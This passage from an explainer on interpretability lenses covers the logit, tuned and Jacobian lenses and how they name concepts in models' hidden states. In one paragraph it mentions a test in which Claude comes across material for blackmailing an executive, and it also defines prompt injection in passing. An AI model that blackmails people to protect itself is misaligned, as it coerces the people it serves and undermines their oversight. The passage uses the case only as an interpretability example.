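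| Pulled-back row for "up" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Effect of the step on "hot" | +1 | +1 |
| Effect of the step on "up" | 0 | 0 |
| Scores from the original, unpulled rows | hot 1, up 2 | hot 3, up 2 |

The pulled-back rows give the right effects in both bases. In the last line, we apply the unembedding directly to the middle state without pulling it back first. The top-scoring word is then "up" in one basis and "hot" in the other, although the two models give the same outputs for the same inputs.

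Logit profiles exist at middle layers, but they are more limited than at the last layer. They hold only for small steps, because the later layers are not linear, and they depend on the text. The same step might raise "hot" after one text and "cold" after another, so each effect would be anchored but the direction would still have no single name. Because attention carries information forward, a hidden state at one position also affects the tokens at all later positions, with a different Jacobian for each.

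### Three substitutes for the later layers

Lens methods replace the rest of the network with something simple enough to apply to any text. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, each layer adds a correction F to the hidden state, so the final logits are

W_U norm( h_ℓ + F_ℓ + … + F_L )

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The three main lenses differ in what they put inside the brackets.

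| Lens | Token scores | Same scores after a linear change of basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U norm( h_ℓ ) | No |
| Tuned lens | W_U norm( T_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) | Yes, after refitting |
| Jacobian lens | W_U norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) | Yes, after recomputing |

The logit lens, from *interpreting GPT*, drops all the later corrections, so it assumes that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates. This is the mistake in the bottom line of the toy table. The lens worked surprisingly well on GPT-2. Early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers came steadily closer to the final prediction. It did much worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token.

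The logit lens systematically favoured some words, even where its output made sense. Averaged over many texts, its token frequencies in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's own by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits by the same measure. The lens may therefore rank a word first regardless of what the hidden state contains.

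The tuned lens fits a matrix T_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's final ones. The constant compensates for later corrections that aren't zero on average, and the matrix allows for coordinates that drift from layer to layer. If the basis were changed by A, refitting would replace T_ℓ with T_ℓA⁻¹ and give the same readout. The method removed most of the bias, and its predictions were consistently better than the logit lens's.

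However, a map fitted to predict the final answer can mislabel earlier layers, because it exploits anything in the hidden state that correlates with that answer, including early clues to a result the model has not yet worked out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, gives the example of a prompt that requires the model to get to "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the network's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the first third of the network, the fitted matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with most influence on the tuned lens also tend to have a large influence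 on the model's output, but the lens can still label such a direction with the name of something that comes later.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the new method in Gurnee and colleagues' paper. It averages the derivative itself:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The average runs over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, from a mix similar to the training data. By default, the final state is the one before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readouts noisier. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the averaged pullback of one token's row, which the paper calls that token's J-lens vector. If the basis changes by the same matrix A in every text, J_ℓ becomes J_ℓA⁻¹ and the scores do not change. A nonlinear change may alter the scores because its derivative differs from text to text.

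The J-lens also treats the rest of the network as a linear function with no constant term. A derivative gives the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by it. The lens also predicts the next token poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found that, through most of the network, it agreed with the model's actual predictions less well than even the logit lens did.

They consider this a strength, and the evidence suggests they are probably right. They assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that is not in the prompt and is not the answer. The J-lens recovered these words more reliably than the other lenses in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. On multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word also changed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding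 direction from either of the other lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the other two lenses as largely useless for interventions, which seems too harsh given that their effect was about half that of the J-lens.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer with its own small experiment, compares the logit lens and the J-lens in one example, using Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and the concept ranked first from layer 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

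### Why average, and over what

Suppose a text asks for the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. A small step towards "spider" would presumably raise the logit of "8", and a Jacobian from this text alone might lead us to label the direction "8". Most other texts about spiders don't involve counting legs, but the step still makes the word "spider" more likely at some point in them, so this effect remains after averaging over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and that using all 1,000 brought only modest further gains.

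The lens includes effects on later positions because a model often represents a concept well before it outputs the word for it. Measuring only the effect on the next token would miss a word due ten tokens later. How much this helps in practice is less clear. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tested variants of the lens on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the right intermediate word was among the lens's top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt set, compared with 17.1 for a version that kept only effects on the same position and 15.0 for one that kept only effects on later positions. Including later positions helped on multilingual prompts (40.1 with them, 33.6 without) but slightly hurt on prompts with typing errors (14.4 with, 16.1 without). Dropping weak effects worked better than either restriction.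 Keeping only the fifth of position pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average to 22.1.

Averaging also loses things. An average of many matrices need not behave like any one of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out. They write the response of the averaged Jacobian to a step v of length one as a product of three factors:

‖ J_ℓ v ‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

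Here a is the average size of the step's effect on the final hidden states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how well the effects at different later positions line up with each other, and ρ_c does the same for different texts. If a step's effect always has size 2 but points one way in half of all texts and the opposite way in the other half, then ρ_c is 0 and the lens shows no effect, even though the step has a clear logit profile in any single text. The lens therefore supplies names only for directions that mean the same thing across texts and positions, and a missing name doesn't show that the outputs leave the direction's meaning undetermined.

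The same analysis shows how words get attached to the directions that survive. Singular value decomposition splits J_ℓ into input directions v_i, strengths σ_i and output directions u_i, and the J-lens vector of token y is

J_ℓᵀg(y) = Σ σ_i ( u_i · g(y) ) v_i

Every token's vector is thus a mixture of the same input directions, so the vector for "spider" need not match any single direction v_i. Each direction's weight in the mixture depends on how strong it remains after the averaging and how well its effect matches the token's row.

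Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict artificial sequences. Hidden variables generated each sequence, and the researchers could set how long a variable kept its value, how fast it cycled and how consistently the tokens reflected it. When they varied how long the values lasted, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run. When they varied the cycling speed, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for consistency across contexts were noisier. In particular, the transformers treated the least consistent variable much more uniformly than the theory predicts. The theory explains what the average favours, but because these are toy models, we don't know how much averaging loses in a large model.

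### Where the words appear

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25 evenly spaced layers, which they number by percentage of depth. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are noise. From about 38 to about 92 per cent, they correspond to recognisable concepts, and after that they correspond to the next token.

The boundaries fall in about the same places on several statistics. In the first third of the network, no small group of tokens scores clearly above the rest, and the top token at one position is little help in predicting the top token at the next. From around 38 per cent of the way through, a few tokens dominate each readout, and the same word tends to stay on top over several positions, as one would expect of a topic rather than a next-token prediction. The rate at which the lens's top tokens match the model's actual prediction rises slowly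 through the middle of the network, then jumps in the last few layers.

One test shows all of this at a single position. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", a token in "crookedly", the middle layers gave "fruit" and "thinking", then "orange". In the final layers, the top token was "edly", and citrus fruits never appeared in the output.

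Calculations can also proceed in steps within the band. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 reached it about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached it only in the last layers.

The boundaries are less sharp than two round numbers suggest. Gurnee and colleagues note that some models change more gradually, and that looking at only 25 layers makes the transitions seem sharper than they are. They also chose the upper boundary after seeing the data and have no independent definition of where intermediate concepts end and preparation for output begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the readouts beyond that boundary uninformative, which is fair if one wants to know about intermediate steps. But the labels there are the most secure, because J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix near the output and all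 three lenses converge on the same words.

### Exchanging Soccer for Rugby

A label should have more support than looking plausible in a list. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens near the upper end of the band, and the model then answered "Soccer".

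They then ran the prompt again and exchanged two components of the hidden state at every position. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". The best approximation of the hidden state h as a mixture of the two has coefficients c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The new hidden state is

h + V( σ(c) − c )

where σ swaps the two coefficients. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". The researchers repeated this with other items from fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, always choosing a replacement that had not been among the model's ten likeliest answers. The replacement reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

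Someone who had reversed the two names would have predicted the opposite result, so the test bears on whether the labels are anchored. But it is partly circular, because the "Rugby" vector is calculated from what makes the model output "Rugby", and the experiment measures that same output. The swap also shows that a vector averaged over a thousand unrelated texts still works in this particular text, with the full nonlinear network and a substantial change.

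The swap also depends on the model's basis, which its outputs don't determine. J-lens vectors are readouts, but the swap uses them as displacements, which is the confusion that Yao, Li and Liu warn about. In a model with identical outputs but a different basis, the same method would generally move the hidden state somewhere else and disturb other tokens. The swap's success in Claude is therefore evidence about the coordinates that training happens to produce, where readouts and displacements seem to point in similar enough directions.

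### Two readings of the empty early layers

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the noise in the first third of the network. There may be nothing to name there yet. Early layers may still be piecing words together and parsing sentences, and concepts may need several layers of processing before the model could put them into words. Or the concepts may already be there in a form that the J-lens cannot decode.

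They do have evidence that the model changes at about the depth where the readouts become legible. They replaced a country's name in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 per cent of depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't merely an artefact of that method. Still, a hidden state between the two countries may contain nameable information about both. With unblended names, the right country began to show up in the J-lens after only a few layers.

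The mathematics partly supports the other reading. Yan and colleagues compare the average Jacobian with the best linear fit, the matrix that predicts later states from earlier ones with the smallest mean squared error. They use Stein's lemma, which implies that the two are equal if the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, suppose h is a single number and the rest of the network computes h³, whose slope at h is 3h². If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best linear fit are both 3. If h is instead always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best linear fit has a slope of about 1.

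The J-lens can go wrong for two reasons. The later layers are nonlinear, so no linear map fits them well, and the hidden states are not Gaussian, so the average slope isn't even the best linear map. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Yan and colleagues suggest this explains why the J-lens fails in early layers.

Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because the hidden states of transformers are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The argument also treats the later state as a function of one hidden state, whereas in a transformer it also depends on the hidden states at other positions, which tend to vary together with the first. A regression would attribute some of their influence to the one state, but a derivative would not, because it holds them fixed. This difference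 is good for the J-lens, because if it were a regression, it should share the tuned lens's tendency to output whatever usually comes next.

The curvature problem doesn't depend on any of this, and it is consistent with another finding by Gurnee and colleagues, that the J-lens vectors at early layers lie almost entirely in a small subspace. Most of the strengths σ_i must then be small, and tens of thousands of tokens must share a few input directions, which would make them hard to tell apart even if the hidden state distinguished the concepts clearly. The lens probably misses things in the early layers, though nobody has shown how much of what it misses has a name. Whatever is in those layers still reaches the outputs through the full network, and the outputs can constrain its label in ways that no linear readout would reveal.

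### Why hidden directions line up with words

The lenses reveal a lot in the middle layers, and this needs an explanation. A model could in principle keep the concept "composer" in one format while it works out an answer, and use a quite different format to say "composer". The lenses would then reveal little of interest in those layers.

The most likely explanation starts with reuse. When a text mentions Mozart, it helps the model to retrieve "composer", "Salzburg" and "opera" at once, because any of them might be needed later in the text. Many different names can bring up "composer", and many later components may need it, so it is efficient for components to write and read the concept along one common direction. Some of those components simply move the concept to the position where the model outputs the word. In texts where this happens, a small step along the common direction raises the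 logit of "composer", so the average derivative can find that direction. If only one component writes a concept and only one other reads it, the concept doesn't need a common direction, and the lens may well miss it.

Training could strengthen the link between a concept's direction in earlier layers and its word's output direction. A model could use any direction for "composer", as long as all its components agree on it. Each training text involves only some of those components and pushes them in a partly arbitrary way. Over many texts, the arbitrary pushes should cancel out, while the push towards the word's output direction keeps recurring. Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model can only produce tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs the least translation at the end. This leads them to a testable prediction that models that also generate images may develop a visual counterpart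 to this format.

None of these arguments requires concepts and tokens to match one to one. Many tokenizers split numbers into digits. A model with such a tokenizer that has computed twenty-two as an intermediate result presumably has a direction for it, but there is no token whose row could be pulled back to find that direction. Even when a concept has a token, an average over ordinary text gives only a rough version of its direction. This imprecision matters more for steering than for reading. A reader can ignore one token that makes no sense in a list of ten, but a steering vector adds its errors to the hidden state along with the concept, and deleting a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind.

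## How well single tokens name hidden concepts

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, but a name is usually a single word. Naming a direction after its top tokens works only if those tokens score clearly higher than the others and the vocabulary has a word for what the direction does.

### Every direction has a top ten

A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so the token vectors can span the whole space, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes for the J-lens. Almost any change to the hidden state therefore raises some logits and lowers others, even if the change represents no concept. If 32,000 token vectors pointed in random directions, a random change would shift their logits by amounts that follow a bell curve, and the largest shift would typically be about four standard deviations above the average.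 As with any other change, we could list the ten tokens whose logits rose most, but those words would be unrelated.

A profile that supports a name has a few related tokens far above all the others. Gurnee and colleagues measure this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows when a few values lie far from the rest. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, five tokens about 19 standard deviations above the average would be enough to raise excess kurtosis to 20.

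They applied the measure to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. SAE training doesn't use the vocabulary, so these directions are a fairly independent set to check against words. One feature, which responds to numeric constraints and ranges, had a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than about 99.9 per cent of the others. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several spellings and languages. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit". Another feature, for the variable in a loop that counts down, had a kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops. A person can still name this second feature from the code that activates it, but not from its logit profile.

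Most features, like the loop variable, lack a sharply peaked profile. The share that have one starts to rise about a third of the way through the network and reaches a maximum of about 15 per cent of the dictionary. This figure excludes features that mainly promote the next token. It also depends on the cut-off for a sharp peak, and an SAE can merge two of the model's directions or split one. The other 85 per cent are not all concepts that lack a word, since those with the least peaked profiles mostly track syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

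### Rebuilding a state from a few words

The same idea applies to whole hidden states. Given a state h and the J-lens vectors v_i, one looks for amounts a_i that minimise

‖ h − Σ a_i v_i ‖, with every a_i ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

The J-space is the set of states that such a sum can match exactly. Without the limit on k, token vectors could rebuild nearly any state, and in many different ways.

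This decomposition can give different words than a ranking by score. Suppose the tokens are "hot" at (1, 0), "warm" at (0.95, 0.31) and "up" at (0, 1), and the state is (2, 1). The scores are 2.21 for "warm", 2 for "hot" and 1 for "up", so the top two words are near-synonyms. But no non-negative mixture of "hot" and "warm" equals (2, 1), so a two-word decomposition must combine "up" with one of them. This removes the redundancy but doesn't determine which temperature word is right.

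Gurnee and colleagues measured how many words it takes to describe a hidden state by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a vector from a random set would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median count was close to zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle layers. Those 25 or so vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the hidden states' variance beyond what random vectors explained.

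### One token, several meanings

Even a sharply peaked profile can mislead, because a token may have several senses and the unembedding has only one row for all of them. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, separate the senses by taking the rows apart. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding instead of on hidden states, which gives

g(y) = μ + Σ z_i(y) d_i + r(y)

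Here μ is the average row, the d_i are features that many tokens share, z_i(y) is the amount of feature i in the row for y, and r(y) is whatever the fit leaves over. Feature i then contributes

( z_i(a) − z_i(b) ) × ( h · d_i )

to the log-odds of token a against token b, where h is the state that the lens passes to the unembedding. The average row cancels out.

Suppose the row for "bug" is twice an insect feature plus three times a software feature. After a text about programming, the state's dot products with the two features might be 0 and 4, which gives "bug" a score of 12. After a text about beetles, they might be 5 and 0, which gives a score of 10. The scores are similar, but they come from different features.

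The real example uses Qwen3.5-2B and the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the leftover contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. He and colleagues then tested the method on sentences with labelled word senses. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions differed most from those for the word's other senses, and used them to classify new sentences. Balanced accuracy, which counts every sense equally, was 90 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B and 92 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with about 41 per cent when they shuffled the sense labels before choosing features. A classifier that used the whole state reached 96 and 97 per cent.

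The ambiguity is in the token, not the hidden state, so someone who labels a direction "bug" can usually find out which kind of bug it is. The features themselves are less stable. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary from a different random start, it recovered about three quarters of the tokens that two earlier dictionaries had shared for a given comparison. Two dictionaries can also break the same score into different contributions.

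Distances between hidden states are a less reliable guide to a word's sense. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states at the same word in two sentences, such as "mouse" when a cat chases it and when it follows "wireless". In three models of very different sizes, the two states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance was 0.07 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.17 in late layers. But the KL divergence between the logit-lens predictions for the next token kept rising across the same layers, from 2 to 11 to 16.

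When Scott and colleagues moved a late-layer state from one sentence into the other, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. A match is guaranteed at the last layer, but their late group included 11 of the 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B. The late-layer states therefore still contained the difference that affected the next token, but cosine distance measured it poorly. This is less surprising given that next-token probabilities don't determine the angles between states.

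A weakness of the study is that some of the measured distances may reflect different sentence openings more than different senses. In one of its examples, "The bank of the river was muddy", the word "river" comes after "bank". A left-to-right model can't use later words, so its state at "bank" contains nothing about a river. Any difference from the state at "bank" in a sentence about deposits comes from the words before "bank".

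### One meaning, many tokens

Other concepts are spread over many rows, none of which stands out. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in various scenarios. They found that the fine-tuning in effect added one constant vector to the hidden state. When they applied the logit lens to that vector, the top ten tokens included "lowering", "reductions", "cautious" and "cautions", along with words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian. The tenth was "clarinet". All ten scored between 0.07 and 0.08.

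Together, the ten tokens suggest a theme that no single token expresses, though it isn't quite the one the training task suggests. Six of them concern reduction and only two concern caution, so someone who knew nothing about the training might have called the vector "decrease" instead of "safety", a name that comes from the task. Wang and colleagues got no interpretable tokens from the vectors for their other tasks, which involved identifying a disguised city or mathematical function.

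Related words can also inflate the apparent number of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list of animals that began with "shark". At the first comma, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, its output was full of animal words, including some that came later in the list. The model was probably representing the category through the vectors of its members rather than thinking about each animal. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. The 25 active vectors therefore probably represent fewer than 25 concepts.

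The J-lens is worse at naming concepts whose words the tokenizer splits. In a test in which Claude discovers material for blackmailing an executive, the lens showed "black" and "ext". A reader who knows the story can complete the first to "blackmail" and probably the second to "extortion", but "black" by itself suggests a colour. When a question required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest token the lens showed was "phot". Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven. Over 126 questions whose hidden intermediate concept was one to four tokens long, the lens found single-token concepts well and got sharply worse as the number of tokens rose. Averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help. These failures reflect the vocabulary more than the model, which answered the questions correctly. Vectors for whole words and phrases can recover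 many of the missing names.

### English words for a Chinese answer

Translation is a harder case because the top token can be clear while its meaning is open to dispute. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small). It answered 大 (big), but in the middle layers the J-lens also showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". When they swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 (long). They concluded that the model in some sense thinks in English and translates at the end. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues had already used the logit lens to decode English-like intermediate steps from texts in other languages.

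Alternatively, the model may have a concept of bigness that belongs to no language, which the lens shows through the nearest token, which happens to be English. Replacing "big" with "long" doesn't decide between these explanations, because it should change the Chinese answer even if "big" is only the nearest token to a language-neutral direction.

The English words could also appear because their token rows are longer. A token's score is the length of its row times the length of the state times the cosine of the angle between them. If a neutral concept lies at the same angle to "big" and 大, but the row for "big" is 20 per cent longer, "big" will score 20 per cent higher and come first at every layer where the two are otherwise equal. Tokens could be ranked by angle instead, but angles depend on the choice of coordinates, which the model's outputs don't determine.

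He et al. found that the readout's language also depends on the language of the texts used to fit the lens. They fitted one J-lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦 (London). In Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 51 to 80 per cent of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. In Ministral-3-8B they disagreed on 64 to 100 per cent, whereas two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10 per cent.

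This makes sense because the J-lens averages over the texts it was fitted on, and in Chinese texts a step towards London mostly produces 伦敦. Row sizes alone can't explain the result, since both lenses use the same unembedding, but they could still determine which token ranks higher when scores are close.

The two readouts often had a common source. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the same unembedding feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75 per cent of prompts. Among cases where the top tokens differed, across all the layers tested, the figure was 44 per cent for Qwen and about 60 per cent for Ministral. This suggests that the two tokens name a shared concept in many of the cases, though the shared direction may still lie closer to English. He and colleagues used only 100 texts per lens in the main comparison. With 300, the top script switched between Latin and Chinese on fewer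 prompts, although the top tokens disagreed about as often. Still, the language of the top token is weak evidence about the language of the concept, and it is safest to read "big" in a readout as whatever "big" and 大 have in common.

### The small part that has names

If token vectors explain at most a tenth of the variance, the rest might contain the same concepts in a form that token vectors don't capture. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building concept vectors without the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They then repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and names it, this time exchanging either the J-space part or the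 remainder.

A second experiment used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out which country a clue refers to before answering a question about that country. The experiment averaged hidden states over different prompts that imply the same intermediate answer.

| Part exchanged | Share of variance (naming) | New item in the top five | Share of variance (two-step) | Top answer changes to match |
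|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | – | 88% | – | 60% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | about 93% | 0% | 85–90% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, which suggests that the remainder had worked through the nameable part.

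The contrast in the naming experiment slightly favors the J-space because the researchers scaled all the parts to the same length. A part with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equal scaling makes it roughly four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The experiment compares the two kinds of direction at equal length and doesn't measure how much each contributes in normal operation. The share of variance doesn't measure importance either, because a change of coordinates that leaves every output unchanged could make it larger or smaller.

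A token vector can also be a poor match for a concept that has a suitable token. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one item for another in sentences that asked about different properties of the item, such as the capital, language or continent of France. The answer changed to match the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent "four" along a direction that differs from the J-lens vector for the token, in which case the label "four" would be right but its token vector would be wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

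### Properties the model uses without naming them

Some names appear only when the model is asked for them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked what word came next, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the J-lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When it was asked what part of speech came next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The same happened with "past" in a passage written in the past tense. The model also correctly continued a text in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect hardly appeared until the model was asked for it.

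A missing name is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the property. The gap is also unsurprising, because a direction that makes adjectives more likely should slightly raise the probability of thousands of adjectives, but wouldn't be expected to raise that of the word "adjective", which is a noun. The outputs support the label when all the tokens are considered together, but a reader who looks only at the top ten could easily miss the pattern.

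A model can also represent the name of a property without representing the property itself, and vice versa. In one test, researchers told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. They tracked the J-lens score of "past" and a separate detector for real past-tense sentences, from which they had removed the J-space part. Across this and three similar properties, the instruction typically raised the name's score by several standard deviations but left the detector within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real past-tense sentences raised the detector by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

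A concept named in the J-lens may have no effect on the task the model is doing. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The label "Spanish" is correct for the J-lens direction, which controls what the model reports about the passage's language, but something the lens doesn't name controls the language the model writes in.

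### Vectors that steer but spell nothing

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that represent a task. A function vector is the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average after prompts without examples. Adding it to the hidden state on a new prompt can make the model perform the task. Nadaf extracted function vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

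The logit lens rarely gave meaningful tokens for these vectors. Even vectors that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", and at most about 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. Few correct answers should be expected, though, because the vector for capital cities is the same for France and Japan and can't point to both Paris and Tokyo. Its name, if it has one, should be something like "capital". The vector for giving a word's first letter fits this idea, because most of its top tokens in one model were single characters, though not the right ones. The other vectors' incoherent tokens are better evidence than the lack of correct answers that the vocabulary has no ready name for these operations, or at least none that the logit lens can find.

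Nadaf mainly compares how often steering produces the correct answer with how often the logit lens finds it. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked, but the lens almost never found the answer at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the lens ranked it in the top ten for at most 5.6 per cent of inputs. A small neural network trained to read the answer from the hidden states succeeded in five of the ten cases, but every decoder Nadaf tried failed in the other five.

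These numbers are less dramatic than they look. The decoders searched hidden states from unsteered prompts, where the model may not have been doing the task at all. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered states, and for capitals in the same Llama model it still found the answer in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. But at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so it should agree with what the model writes. The two probably differ because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens had to find it as the very next one. Nadaf did not test whether the J-lens, which also looks for effects on later tokens, would name these vectors, though this would be fairly easy to do.

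### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Researchers often name SAE features after the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature's effects can suggest a different name. They took 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed each feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," raises the listed tokens' probability and rank.

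One feature in layer 8 had various spellings of "primary" as its top tokens, and it activated mostly on "primary", for an input score of 0.82. Its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". "Primary" is therefore a good name for what the feature detects, but not for what it makes the model write. A feature in layer 22 had "hair" as its top token and an input score of 0, yet amplifying it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

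Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. Even when a feature scored high on both, its top token did not always match its effect. One such feature had "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it produced "lenses". Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times as effective, and that the inputs that activate a feature were a poor guide to its effect on the output. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues to describe features by both their activating inputs and their effect on the output.

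In the middle layers, both scores were low. This may mean that the features there do intermediate work rather than detect or produce words. But both scores rely on the logit lens, which works worst before the late layers. The input score also counts only exact tokens. The "limit" feature in Claude would get a low input score because "restricted by a half-plane" contains no form of the word "limit". Yet the name fits both what activates the feature and what the J-lens shows for it.

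## Concepts named by phrases, questions or new words

A vocabulary with no token for "prompt injection" (hiding instructions for a model in text that it will read) can still express the idea by combining tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion different pairs, and the number of possible sentences has no practical limit. A phrase, question or description may therefore pick out a concept that has no token, and people can also invent a word for it. But the unembedding has rows only for single tokens, so something else has to connect these longer names to the hidden state.

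### Words that span several tokens

The J-lens can only show single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists this restriction among the method's limitations. A ranked list also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about the eight legs of one spider or about the legs of eight spiders.

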